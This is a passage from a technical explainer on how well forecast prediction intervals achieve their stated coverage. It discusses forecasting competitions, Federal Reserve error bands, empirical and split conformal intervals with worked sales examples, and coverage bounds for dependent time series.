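A method that covers 91% of outcomes and one that covers 99% both have an ACD of 0.04, so the measure doesn't distinguish intervals that are too narrow from those that are too wide. It can also be zero for a method that covers 90% of outcomes in half the series and 100% in the other half.

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods. The two with the most accurate point forecasts also came close to 95% coverage, so intervals for large collections of real series need not be too narrow. Entrants could detect the fault that the 1987 study had exposed. Castle and colleagues, for example, held back a further block of observations from the end of each series, as long as the forecast horizon, to imitate the competition while developing their method. Errors on such a block are genuine forecast errors, and 100,000 series provide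 a great many of them.

Even with 1.28 million outcomes, chance could have affected the measured coverage noticeably, because the outcomes are not independent. The 18 forecasts for a monthly series all start from the same date, so one early change of trend can make most of them miss. A recession can also affect thousands of series at once. The organizers anonymized the series and did not disclose their dates, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

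A single coverage figure for a whole competition can also hide large differences between types of series. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) reports how often outcomes in the M3 data fell below given percentiles of the forecast distribution. For ARIMA models in one category of series, 90.0% of outcomes lay between the 5th and 95th percentiles, matching the intended 90%. In another category only 75.7% did, with 14.9% below the range and 9.4% above it.

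Some conventional intervals are too wide. freerangestats.info's *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* tested intervals for a combination of two models on the M-competition, M3 and tourism series. The 80% intervals for monthly data contained more than 80% of the actual values. Coverage was acceptable for the 80% intervals on yearly and quarterly data and for the 95% intervals.

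### The Federal Reserve's error bands

Central banks publish ranges for growth and inflation, and the US Federal Reserve bases its own on the record of past forecasts. Its policy committee has published the typical size of past errors alongside its projections since late 2007. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, explain the calculation, which is separate for each variable, horizon and quarter of publication:

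1. Collect the forecasts of the past 20 years from up to six sources, among them the committee, the Federal Reserve's staff, the Congressional Budget Office and two private surveys.
2. For each source, compute the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error.
3. Average the RMSEs across the sources.
4. Add the result to the committee's median projection, and subtract it, to get the limits of the band.

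The RMSE of unemployment forecasts three years ahead is about 2 percentage points, so a projection of 5% has a band from 3% to 7%. Because the band is based on the errors of forecasts that people issued at the time, it also reflects the sources of uncertainty that a plug-in formula ignores.

A band of one RMSE on either side of the forecast covers 68% of outcomes if future errors are normal, average zero and are as large as past ones. Reifschneider and Tulip round this to "about 70 percent". The same band would cover 58% of outcomes if errors were spread evenly over a range, and 76% if they followed a double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

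They counted how many of the errors from 1996 to 2015 were within one RMSE, at horizons from 0 to 13 quarters. Coverage ranged from 63% to 78% for economic growth, from 55% to 84% for consumer price inflation and from 55% to 83% for the three-month Treasury bill rate. For unemployment it ranged from 73% to 85%, above 68% at every horizon. However, the same errors determined the width of the band, so coverage was checked on the data used to fit it, as in the check that intervals passed in the M-competition.

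One rare, large error could produce the high coverage for unemployment. Suppose that errors are normal with an RMSE of 1 point in 19 ordinary years, and that the error in one crisis year is 4 points. The RMSE over all 20 years is

√((19 × 1² + 4²)/20) = 1.32,

and a band of that width covers about 81% of outcomes in an ordinary year. When the crisis year drops out of the 20-year window, the band shrinks by a quarter, even if another crisis is just as likely as before.

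The real bands are sensitive to the sample period in the same way. RMSEs for growth and unemployment were substantially larger for 1996–2015 than for 1988–2007, because the later period includes the financial crisis and its aftermath. Reifschneider and Tulip note that using the later figures implicitly assumes one such crisis every 20 years. Forecast errors had also become markedly smaller in the mid-1980s.

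Interest rate forecasts had a different problem, which was bias. At 13 quarters ahead, forecasts of the Treasury bill rate were 1.8 percentage points too high on average, and 45% of outcomes fell below the band while none fell above it. A symmetric band around a biased forecast can't have the right share of outcomes on each side. Reifschneider and Tulip think part of the bias came from a slow fall in the economy's normal interest rate, which forecasters were late to recognize.

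Few of the departures from 68% are statistically significant. Reifschneider and Tulip tested them by simulating 10,000 histories of normally distributed errors, with the same correlations over time and between forecasters as the actual errors. A departure as large as the one for unemployment five quarters ahead, where coverage was 85%, occurred in about one simulation in ten. As they acknowledge, the test has little power, because 20 years of correlated errors contain few independent observations. The record is therefore compatible with 70% coverage, but also with coverage some way above or below it.

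### Averages over 10 to 50 years

Pension systems and climate policy need forecasts over decades, where errors in the choice of model have more time to accumulate. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested 68% intervals for the average value of a series over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They used 136 annual series, covering ten variables in up to 18 countries over roughly 150 years. They fitted six models to the first 48 years of each series, issued forecasts, then moved forward one year and repeated the process to the end of the data.

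The table gives median coverage for three of the models. Here, "stationary" describes series that plausibly return to a stable average, such as growth in output per person, and "non-stationary" describes series that may drift indefinitely, such as interest rates.

| Model | Type of series | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values | Stationary | 50% | 42% | 27% |
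| First-order autoregression | Stationary | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Random walk | Stationary | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Independent values | Non-stationary | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| First-order autoregression | Non-stationary | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Random walk | Non-stationary | 70% | 72% | 78% |

The variance formulas explain the extreme figures. If yearly values are independent with variance σ², the average of the next h values has variance σ²/h, so the interval narrows as the horizon grows. If the series is a random walk whose yearly changes have variance σ², the average has variance of about hσ²/3, so the interval widens without limit. For stationary series, the random walk's intervals were typically 6.6 times as long as the independent model's at 10 years and 24 times as long at 50. Their coverage was 95% to 100% instead of the intended 68%, the clearest overcoverage in any of these studies.

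Lunsford and West conclude that, at horizons of 10 and 25 years, the autoregression is reasonably well calibrated for stationary series and the random walk for non-stationary ones. They found no well-calibrated model at 50 years. To benefit from this, a forecaster has to know whether a series is stationary. Lunsford and West classified the variables by their estimated persistence over the whole exercise, which a forecaster in 1918 could not have done.

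Better coverage did not always mean a better interval score. For stationary series at 10 years, the independent model covered only 50% of outcomes, but it scored about the same as the autoregression because its much shorter intervals made up for the extra misses.

The forecasts provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Output growth gives 93 ten-year forecasts for each country, but each shares nine of its ten years with the next, and at most ten don't overlap. At 25 years there are four separate periods, and at 50 years only two. Even if separate periods were independent and true coverage were 68%, the standard error of measured coverage would be 15 percentage points with ten periods, 23 with four and 33 with two. A country with 100% coverage at 50 years therefore provides almost no evidence that its intervals are too wide. Pooling many countries helps less than it would if their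 outcomes were independent, since they went through some of the same wars and depressions. Lunsford and West chose 68% intervals because judging 90% or 95% intervals would require more outcomes in the tails than the data are likely to contain.

### A 2026 test on randomly split data

Conventional intervals can come close to their stated coverage when the test cases resemble the calibration data. *pintervals* (2026), which describes a package for the statistical language R, includes a simulation with a nominal level of 90%. On average, intervals based on the normal curve covered 90.7% of outcomes, those based on the logistic curve 90.3%, and bootstrap intervals 89.8%. Conformal intervals covered 89.9%. In individual runs, each method's coverage was typically less than one percentage point from 90%.

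Each run divided the data at random into a calibration set and a test set, so neither set came later than the other and no trend could change between them. Gardner instead calculated his interval widths from errors on the fitting data and tested the intervals on later values. His 90% normal intervals covered 72.7% of those values across the 1,001 M-competition series.

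## How can ranking past errors guarantee coverage?

Gardner's intervals were too narrow because he measured errors on the data used for fitting. One remedy is to measure them on data the model has not seen, as Williams and Goodman proposed in 1971. In their procedure, as Chatfield describes it, the forecaster splits the past into two parts, fits the model to the first and forecasts the second. The forecaster then moves one observation from the second part to the first, refits, forecasts again, and continues to the end of the series. The percentiles of the resulting errors give the limits for the next forecast.

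Williams and Goodman tried this on monthly numbers of business telephone lines in service. The errors looked more like a skewed gamma distribution than a normal one. This did not matter for the intervals, because their limits came directly from the observed errors. The results were promising, but the repeated refitting was probably too much for the computers of the early 1970s. Gardner wrote in 1988 that the procedure was so tedious that nobody seemed to have reported an application since.

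### Empirical prediction intervals

Statisticians now call a range based on out-of-sample errors an empirical prediction interval. Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling distributions of post-sample forecasting errors*, found that such errors had quite different characteristics from model-fitting errors. Like the errors behind the Federal Reserve's bands, out-of-sample errors reflect the sources of uncertainty that a plug-in formula ignores.

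*Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) gives conditions under which coverage approaches the nominal level as the series grows, whatever the forecasting model. The series must be stationary and ergodic, which means that averages over a long enough stretch settle at their true values. The forecaster must also fit the model to a moving window of fixed length. With a growing window, as in the 1971 procedure, the early errors come from less precisely estimated models than the later ones, so they are not a fair sample of future errors.

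They then simulated series of 120 observations, with windows of 30, and compared 80% empirical intervals with the usual normal formula.

| Simulated case | Steps ahead | Normal formula | Empirical interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, normal errors | 1 | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct model, exponential errors | 1 | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| Forecasts too high by one standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 59.5% | 78.2% |
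| Random walk model for a stationary series | 10 | 91.6% | 76.3% |
| Stationary model for a random walk | 10 | 67.5% | 71.2% |

The series in the first four rows is an autoregression with φ = 0.85. The empirical intervals are much less sensitive to a wrong model or error distribution, but their coverage is below 80% in every row. This doesn't contradict the theory, which only describes what happens as the series grows without limit.

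### The rank argument

Part of the shortfall comes from counting only the past errors and not the next one. Suppose there are ten past absolute errors and the forecaster wants a 90% interval. The ten errors divide the line from zero upwards into eleven gaps. If the past errors and the next one are exchangeable and all different, the next one is equally likely to fall in any gap. Nine gaps lie below the ninth smallest error, so using that error as the half-width gives coverage of 9/11, or 81.8%, even though nine of the ten past errors are no larger. Using the largest error gives 10/11, or 90.9%.

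For the general proof, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the past scores, Sₙ₊₁ the score of the next forecast, and S₍ₖ₎ the k-th smallest of the n past scores. Suppose the n + 1 scores are exchangeable and no two are equal.

1. Every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, so the new score has probability 1/(n + 1) of being the smallest, the same probability of being the second smallest, and so on up to the largest.
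2. The new score is below S₍ₖ₎ exactly when fewer than k past scores are below the new one, which means that its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or less.
3. There are k such ranks, so P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ S₍ₖ₎) = k/(n + 1).

To get coverage of at least 1 − α, the forecaster takes the smallest k for which k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α. This is

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than one to k, so

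1 − α ≤ coverage < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The proof doesn't use the shape of the distribution, and it holds for any n for which k is no larger than n.

Ties can only raise coverage. If tied scores are ordered at random, the new score is still equally likely to take any rank, and a rank of k or less still guarantees that it is no larger than S₍ₖ₎. But a new score with a higher rank is also covered if it equals S₍ₖ₎. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new score ties with a past one. This excess can be large. If a forecast for a slow-selling product is exactly right on 97% of days, any interval that includes the forecast covers at least 97% of outcomes.

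The rank argument explains some of the shortfall in the simulations. Lee and Scholtes had 90 one-step errors for each series, and their 80% interval ran from the 10th smallest signed error to the 82nd. If the errors were exchangeable, this range would contain the next one with probability (82 − 10)/91 = 79.1%. Starting from the ninth smallest would have raised this to 80.2%. Measured coverage was lower, at 77.9%, probably because successive errors are not quite exchangeable. At ten steps, errors from neighboring dates share most of the same random shocks, and the difference is larger. The ranks alone would give 78.0%, but coverage for the same model was 73.0%.

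### Split conformal prediction

Wilks used ranks in this way in 1941 to construct tolerance regions, which contain a stated share of a population whatever its distribution. Conformal prediction applies the same idea to a forecaster's scores. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published an early form in 1998. The version now called full conformal prediction requires refitting the model for every candidate value of the outcome, which takes a lot of computing. Papadopoulos and co-authors introduced the split version, which needs only one fit, in 2002. Lei and co-authors brought the method to a wider statistical audience in 2018 with *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Regression*, where they also proved the upper bound on coverage for scores without ties. The method has since reached other fields, including economics through Paul and Schaffer's *An introduction to conformal inference for economists*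 (2024).

Split conformal prediction has four steps:

1. Set aside n past observations as the calibration set, and fit the forecaster to the others.
2. Forecast each calibration observation and compute its score, for example the absolute error.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest.
4. Forecast the new value and issue the interval from forecast − q to forecast + q.

Suppose the manufacturer from the first section has fitted a sales model and kept 19 later quarters for calibration. These invented figures are actual sales minus the forecast, in units:

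−46, 108, 17, −171, 60, −4, 95, −133, 38, −77, 236, −23, 52, 119, −31, −86, 11, 148, −69.

Without their signs and in order of size, they are

4, 11, 17, 23, 31, 38, 46, 52, 60, 69, 77, 86, 95, 108, 119, 133, 148, 171, 236.

For a 90% interval, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 171. If the model forecasts 1,000 units for next quarter, the interval runs from 829 to 1,171. An 80% interval uses the 16th score and extends 133 units in each direction. A 95% interval uses the 19th and extends 236.

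The 90% interval is wide enough for 18 of the 19 past errors, or 94.7%. It has to cover more than 90% of past errors to be sure of covering 90% of new ones. The excess shrinks as the number of past errors grows. With 999 errors, the interval has to cover 900, or 90.1%.

Only the 18th score affects the width. If the largest error had been 2,000 units instead of 236, the 90% interval would be the same, whereas one from a formula that assumes normal errors and uses the root mean squared error of these 19 quarters would widen from 1,000 ± 164 to 1,000 ± 767. But because the size of the largest error doesn't affect the ranked interval, that interval doesn't indicate how bad a miss could be.

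The rank argument applies to the absolute error and to any other score that the forecaster fixes before looking at the calibration set. The interval consists of all values whose score would be no larger than q. One common score is the absolute error divided by an estimate of the typical error in the circumstances. If q is then 1.7, and the estimated standard deviation is 91 units in calm quarters and 243 in turbulent ones, the interval extends 155 units either way in calm quarters and 413 in turbulent ones. Conformalized quantile regression uses the distance by which an outcome falls outside the fitted limits, counted as negative when it falls inside. Both limits then move outwards by q, or inwards if q is negative. All these scores give the same guarantee of 90% coverage on average, but Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because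 a poor one can make the intervals very wide.

### What a bad forecaster costs

The guarantee holds even when the forecaster is poor. Suppose a programming error makes every forecast in the example 300 units too low. The forecast for next quarter is then 700 instead of 1,000, and each of the 19 signed errors is 300 units higher. The 18th smallest absolute error becomes 448, so the interval runs from 252 to 1,148. It still has 90% coverage, but it is 2.6 times as wide as before, and nearly all its misses will be sales above the upper limit.

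Ranking the signed errors removes this problem. The forecaster allows a 5% chance of a miss on each side and finds a separate limit for each. With 19 errors, these limits are the smallest and largest signed errors, since the next error has one chance in 20 of falling below all the others and the same chance of exceeding them all. For the correct program, this gives an interval from 1,000 − 171 = 829 to 1,000 + 236 = 1,236. The faulty program's signed errors run from 129 to 536, which gives the same interval, from 700 + 129 = 829 to 700 + 536 = 1,236. A constant bias therefore doesn't change the interval. The interval is wider than the original one, at 407 units instead of 342, because its upper limit now depends on the largest error.

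Ranking past errors cannot correct a model that misses a pattern in the data. If sales peak every December and the model has no seasonal term, its errors are large and the interval has to be wide enough to allow for them. The forecaster can only narrow the interval by improving the model.

The guarantee fails if the forecaster has already used the calibration set to fit or choose the model. A very flexible model fitted to that set could reproduce all 19 values exactly, so every score and the width of the interval would be zero. A less obvious mistake is to fit two models, keep the one with the smaller errors on the calibration set, and then use the same errors to set the width. Angelopoulos and colleagues set an exercise asking why the guarantee no longer holds in this case. The chosen model's errors are small partly by luck, as they are when textbook intervals are calculated after model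 selection. A forecaster has to compare models on the fitting data or on a third set of observations.

Splitting 38 quarters of sales in half also leaves only 19 to fit the model, which will probably forecast less well and so need a wider interval. Full conformal prediction and a related method, the jackknife+, use every observation both to fit the model and to measure its errors, but they require more computing.

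### The smallest usable calibration set

The formula for k can give a number larger than n. With eight errors and a 90% target, k is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth error. Even the largest of the eight covers only 8/9, or 88.9%. Split conformal prediction then returns an infinite interval, since no past error is large enough to support the guarantee. For a finite interval, (n + 1)(1 − α) must be no larger than n, which means

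n ≥ 1/α − 1.

| Nominal coverage | Calibration errors needed | With a separate limit for each side |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 199 |

A manufacturer with quarterly data would need almost 25 years of calibration errors for a 99% interval. Many real series are too short even for a 95% interval. The 20 annual series that Gardner examined separately had 19.7 fitted observations on average, and ten of them had 13 or fewer. Calibrating a 95% interval for a typical series in this group would leave almost no data to fit a model.

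Parametric methods can give finite intervals with fewer observations because they assume the shape of the tails. A normal formula can estimate the 99.5% point from five observations, even though none of them is near it, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the tails being close to normal.

Just above the minimum size, a small change in n can change coverage noticeably. With nine errors and a 90% target, the forecaster uses the largest error, and coverage is exactly 90%. With 18 errors, k is ⌈17.1⌉ = 18, so the forecaster still uses the largest, and coverage rises to 18/19, or 94.7%. With 19 errors, the forecaster can use the second largest, and coverage returns to 90%. Calibration sets of 9, 19, 29 and so on avoid this excess for 90% intervals.

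### How much realised coverage varies

The coverage figures so far are marginal. Ranks also explain why, as the first section mentioned, the realised coverage of a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution if the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

Let F(s) be the probability that a score is at most s. An interval with half-width S₍ₖ₎ has realised coverage F(S₍ₖ₎). Applying F to each score turns the scores into independent uniform draws between 0 and 1 without changing their order. Realised coverage is therefore distributed like the k-th smallest of n such draws, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), which agrees with the rank argument.

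With 19 errors and a 90% target, this is Beta(18, 2), and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/21), or 6.5 percentage points. Realised coverage is below 80% when at least 18 of the 19 uniform draws are below 0.8. The probability of this is

19 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁹ = 0.083,

so about one manufacturer in twelve would unknowingly have intervals with less than 80% coverage. About 42% would have less than 90%, and the others would have more.

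| Calibration errors | Score used for a 90% interval | Standard deviation of realised coverage | Chance that it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | 9.0 points | 13% |
| 19 | 18th | 6.5 points | 8% |
| 39 | 36th | 4.7 points | 3% |
| 99 | 90th | 3.0 points | 0.3% |

The hit rate in an ordinary test reflects both this variation and sampling variation. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) notes that a validation set of at least a million cases makes the sampling variation negligible. That is feasible with a simulation but not with sales records.

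A forecaster who wants more protection against an unlucky calibration set can choose a larger error from the ranking. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives conditions under which realised coverage reaches a target with a stated level of confidence, and shows that they also follow from classical results on tolerance regions. With 99 errors, using the 95th smallest instead of the 90th gives at least 90% realised coverage for 97.5% of calibration sets. With 19 errors, even the largest gives only 86% confidence of reaching 90% coverage, because all 19 fall below the 90th percentile of the error distribution with probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. Reaching 95% confidence requires at least 29 errors.

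Vovk gives both a simple formula and an exact calculation, and the difference between them is considerable in small samples. By the simple formula, a nominal 90% interval has realised coverage of at least

0.9 − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 19 errors and 95% confidence, this is only 62%. The exact calculation uses the binomial distribution and gives 77%.

These results need independent scores, while the average guarantee needs only exchangeable ones. The tickets drawn from a hat in the first section are exchangeable but not independent. If 20 tickets carry different forecast errors and a forecaster draws 19 of them to calibrate a 90% interval, marginal coverage is exactly 90%. But only one ticket is left after the draws, so realised coverage is 100% nine times in ten and zero otherwise.

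## How much coverage is lost when observations depend on one another?

The rank argument requires exchangeable scores, but forecast errors in a time series often depend on one another. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a temperature forecaster that is calibrated on a long mild spell and makes its next forecast after a sudden heat spike. Hot days tend to follow hot days, so the next error will probably be larger than most of the past ones.

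Dependence changes how the newest error ranks against earlier ones. If three successive signed errors follow a stationary normal autoregression with φ = 0.9, the newest is the largest with probability 37.1%, compared with 33.3% for exchangeable errors. It is the smallest equally often and ranks in the middle only 25.8% of the time, because the second error is next to both of the others in time and tends to rank between them. An upper limit set at the larger of the previous two errors therefore covers the next one with probability 62.9%, compared with 66.7% if the errors were exchangeable.

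The forecaster can also create dependence. Suppose quarterly sales are independent and normal, and the manufacturer always forecasts that next quarter's sales will equal this quarter's. A strike that cuts sales for one quarter then causes two large errors in a row, one when sales fall and one when they recover. The errors are not exchangeable, even though the sales are. The newest of three signed errors is the largest only 31.7% of the time, so the same upper limit covers the newest error 68.3% of the time, slightly more than it should. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, point out that standard conformal results don't apply to forecasters that use recent values, even when the data are exchangeable.

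### Mixing

In many series, observations depend less on one another the further apart they are in time. This quarter's sales may help a lot in predicting next quarter's, but hardly at all in predicting sales ten years from now. Statisticians call this property mixing, and they measure it by how nearly independent two stretches of a series are when a gap separates them.

The relevant version here is β-mixing. Suppose we keep all the observations up to some date, drop the next τ, and replace all the later ones with those from an independent rerun of the same process. The coefficient β(τ) is the most this replacement can change the probability of any event, for the worst choice of date. If β(5) is 0.02, treating stretches separated by five observations as independent changes no probability by more than 2 percentage points.

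A series is β-mixing if β(τ) approaches zero as the gap τ grows. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, note that β(τ) falls exponentially for standard ARMA models and for GARCH models, in which the variance changes over time. For a normal first-order autoregression with coefficient φ, small values of β(τ) are approximately φ^(τ+1)/π. With φ = 0.9, β(τ) is about 0.10 at a gap of 10 steps and 0.01 at 32.

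### The switch coefficient

Barber and Pananjady bound the coverage lost when split conformal prediction is used on time series without adjustment. They begin with a forecaster pretrained on separate data.

The proof starts from a fact that holds under any dependence. In a list of n + 1 scores, at least 90% are no larger than the ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, so a position picked at random from the list has at least a 90% chance of being covered. But the forecaster needs coverage at the last position, so the loss of coverage depends on how far that position differs from a typical one.

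To compare the last position with position j, Barber and Pananjady delete τ scores and switch the order of the two stretches that remain. With ten scores, j = 3 and τ = 5, the two lists are

(S₁, S₂, S₈, S₉, S₁₀) and (S₉, S₁₀, S₁, S₂, S₃).

Each list has a stretch of two scores followed by a stretch of three, and five deleted scores separated the two stretches in the original series. The first list ends with the newest score, and the second ends with the third score in the series. If the series is stationary and a gap of five makes the stretches independent, the two lists have the same joint distribution. Otherwise their distributions may differ, and the switch coefficient is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions.

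The rest of the proof has three steps:

1. Deleting τ of the n + 1 scores moves the limit by at most τ places in the ranking, which costs at most τ/(n + 1) in coverage.
2. The chance that the final score lies within the limit calculated from its own list differs between the two lists by at most the switch coefficient.
3. Averaging over all positions j shows that the last position has coverage of at least 1 − α, minus τ/(n + 1), minus the average switch coefficient.

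In a stationary series, the switch coefficient is at most 2β(τ), because each list is within β(τ) of a list whose stretches are independent. The coefficient can be much smaller than this bound. For example, the tickets drawn from a hat in the first section depend on one another, but their switch coefficients are all zero because the tickets are exchangeable.

In 2023, Barber and three co-authors used an earlier measure, which compares the series before and after swapping the last observation with a single earlier one. This measure can be large in a strongly dependent series because the swapped values no longer fit their neighbors. Moving whole stretches of the series instead keeps most neighboring values together.

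### How large the loss can be

Let n be the number of calibration observations and L the number of preceding observations that the forecaster uses for each forecast. For a stationary series and a pretrained forecaster, Barber and Pananjady prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − min { (τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ) },

where the minimum is over whole numbers τ from 0 to n − 2L. The forecaster doesn't have to choose τ, which appears only in the proof. A longer gap makes the stretches more nearly independent but requires deleting more scores, and the bound uses the best compromise.

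L appears in the bound for two reasons. The first L observations have too little history to be scored, which leaves n − L past scores plus the new one. Scores that are close together also share some inputs, so the gap between scores has to be L steps longer than the gap between observations. For independent data, β(0) is zero and the loss is at most L/(n − L + 1). In that case, the manufacturer who forecasts no change has L = 1 and loses at most 1 percentage point of coverage with 100 quarters of data.

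Barber and Pananjady illustrate the problem with a moving average of order t, in which each error is the sum of the current random shock and the previous t. The forecaster is pretrained and has no memory, so L = 0. If t is 5, errors six or more steps apart have no shocks in common, so deleting five consecutive errors leaves the stretches on either side independent. β(5) is therefore zero, and the coverage loss is at most 5/(n + 1). With 500 calibration points, this bound is 5/501, or 1.0 percentage points, so a 90% interval has at least 89.0% coverage. With 50 calibration points, the bound is 5/51, or 9.8 percentage points, and the guaranteed coverage falls to 80.2%.

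The next table adds two normal autoregressions, with β(τ) approximated as above. The forecaster always predicts the mean of the series, so L is again zero.

| Largest possible loss, in percentage points | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average of order 5 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Autoregression, φ = 0.5 | 9.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Autoregression, φ = 0.9 | 40 | 8.4 | 1.3 |

The bound is nearly useless for a persistent series with 50 observations and fairly tight for any of the three series with 5,000. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound. Barber and Pananjady simulated the moving average with a million trials for each setting, and the loss appeared to grow in proportion to t/n, as the bound does.

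In practice, most forecasters fit their model to an earlier part of the same series. The first calibration observations then come immediately after the training data and may depend on the fitted model more than later ones do. The proof handles this by also deleting the first τ* calibration scores. With n₁ calibration observations, the largest possible loss becomes the minimum over τ and τ* of

(τ + ατ* + L)/(n₁ − τ* − L + 1) + 2β(τ) + 2β(τ*).

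For the moving average of order 5 and a 90% interval, setting both gaps to 5 gives a bound on the coverage loss of 5.5/496, or 1.1 percentage points, with 500 calibration observations. With 50 observations, the bound is 5.5/46, or 12.0 points. Training on the same series therefore adds little to the bound if dependence is short-range and the calibration set is large.

Dependence can also cause overcoverage, as it did for the no-change forecaster. Barber and Pananjady prove that, for a pretrained forecaster and scores without ties, coverage exceeds the nominal level by at most the same dependence terms plus a small amount for rounding.

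### Could the bound be much smaller?

Barber and Pananjady also construct a series that limits how much the bound can be improved. They choose a number b between 0 and 1. With probability b/4, the scores climb steadily through a very long list of values, so the newest is almost always the largest and the interval misses it. Otherwise the scores are independent. For this series, the bound for a forecaster without memory is at most b, and the actual loss is at least about (1 − α)b/4. With b = 0.1 and a 90% interval, coverage is about 87.75%, a loss of 2.25 points, while the bound allows up to 10.

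A bound that uses only these mixing coefficients and holds for every stationary series can therefore be at most about 4.4 times smaller. But the example is unusual because whether the scores climb is decided once for the whole series, so the dependence doesn't weaken as the gap grows. The example doesn't show that a moving average's coverage loss reaches a quarter of what its bound allows.

The earlier analysis by Oliveira and colleagues also covers the unmodified method, but its bound shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. Barber and Pananjady give that bound for a pretrained forecaster as roughly √(τ/n) + 2β(τ), ignoring logarithmic factors. For the moving average of order 5 with 500 calibration points, the first term is 10 percentage points, compared with 1 in the newer bound. Multiplying the sample by 100 reduces the first term to a tenth of its size and the newer bound to a hundredth.

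The difference comes from the method of proof. Oliveira and colleagues first bound how far the observed distribution of scores can stray from the true distribution. This error shrinks like 1/√n even for independent data. With 500 independent scores and a 90% interval, their bound allows a coverage loss of about 8 percentage points, although the true loss is below 0.2. That small loss arises because they use the 450th smallest score instead of the 451st. They make no correction because, they argue, no obvious one restores exact coverage under dependence. Besides average coverage, their approach also bounds the share of outcomes covered over a test period and the coverage within broad groups of cases.

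Another option is thinning, which means calibrating on only one score in every K so that the scores used are further apart. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) analyzes this for Markov chains, in which the future depends on the past only through the current state. If t_mix is the time the chain takes to become nearly independent of its starting point, the coverage loss using all the scores is at most of order √(t_mix ln(n)/n). Thinning reduces this bound to order t_mix/(n ln n). Barber and Pananjady later showed that much of this improvement is possible without discarding data, since their bound is of order ln(n)/n when β(τ) falls exponentially.

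### Series that do not mix

Some simple series don't satisfy a mixing condition. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, and each step adds the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1, and halves the total. The toss becomes the first binary digit of the new value, and the earlier digits move one place to the right. A value far in the future therefore still contains all the digits of the present one, so β(τ) doesn't approach zero, even though the present value has almost no effect on the size of the future one.

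Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, use a measure of dependence that reflects this. They replace one past shock, such as a single coin toss, and measure how much the change affects whether a score k steps later falls below a threshold. Θ is the sum of these effects over all k, taking the most sensitive threshold for each. If Θ is finite, the forecaster is pretrained and n is large enough, coverage differs from 1 − α by at most

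2/n + 3(Θ²/(4n))^(1/3).

This covers more kinds of series, but the bound is loose. For the coin-toss series, their estimates of the individual effects sum to a Θ of at most 4.4. At that value, the condition on n requires about 39,000 calibration points for a 90% interval, and the bound is still 15 percentage points. In their simulation of a closely related series, actual coverage was 88.8% with 32 points and 90.2% with 4,096. Under an extra condition on the distribution of the scores, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, which is slower than the rate under exponential mixing.

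### Is an observed hit rate abnormal?

Dependence often affects the spread of coverage more than its average. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) studies calibration scores that come in clusters. Suppose 99 scores consist of nine independent clusters of 11 identical scores, and the new score is independent of them all. The 90th smallest score is then the largest of the nine cluster values, so marginal coverage is still exactly 90%. But realised coverage varies as it would with nine independent scores. Its standard deviation is 9 percentage points, compared with 3 for 99 independent scores, and the chance that it falls below 80% is 13% instead of 0.3%.

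In a time series, the latest calibration score helps predict the next one. Ramos and colleagues derive realised coverage for a normal autoregression with standard deviation 1. If φ is 0.9 and the upper limit is at the 90th percentile, 1.28, coverage one step ahead is 99.8% when the last value was 0 and 44% when it was 1.5. Twenty steps ahead, coverage in the 1.5 case rises to 87%, because the last value has lost most of its influence.

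Zhai and colleagues study the hit rate over a test period, which they call realized coverage, although it is an observed share and not a probability. They prove a central limit theorem for this hit rate. With n calibration scores and m test scores, both large, it is approximately normal around 1 − α with standard error

σ √(1/n + 1/m),

where σ² is the sum, over all time lags, of the covariances between hits at the true 1 − α limit. For independent scores only lag zero contributes, and σ² is α(1 − α). With 99 calibration errors and 100 forecasts, this gives the 4.2 points found in the first section. If hits tend to follow hits and misses tend to follow misses, σ is larger.

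Zhai and colleagues simulated two models with changing volatility. In the first, the variance depends on the size of the previous value, and in the second, it follows a persistent process of its own. The standard deviation of the hit rate was 1.40 times as large as for independent scores in the first model and 1.97 times as large in the second. A test that assumed exchangeability, with a intended false alarm rate of 5%, had actual rates of 16% and 32%, respectively. These figures are for 524,288 calibration scores and as many test scores, so a larger sample does not correct the error.

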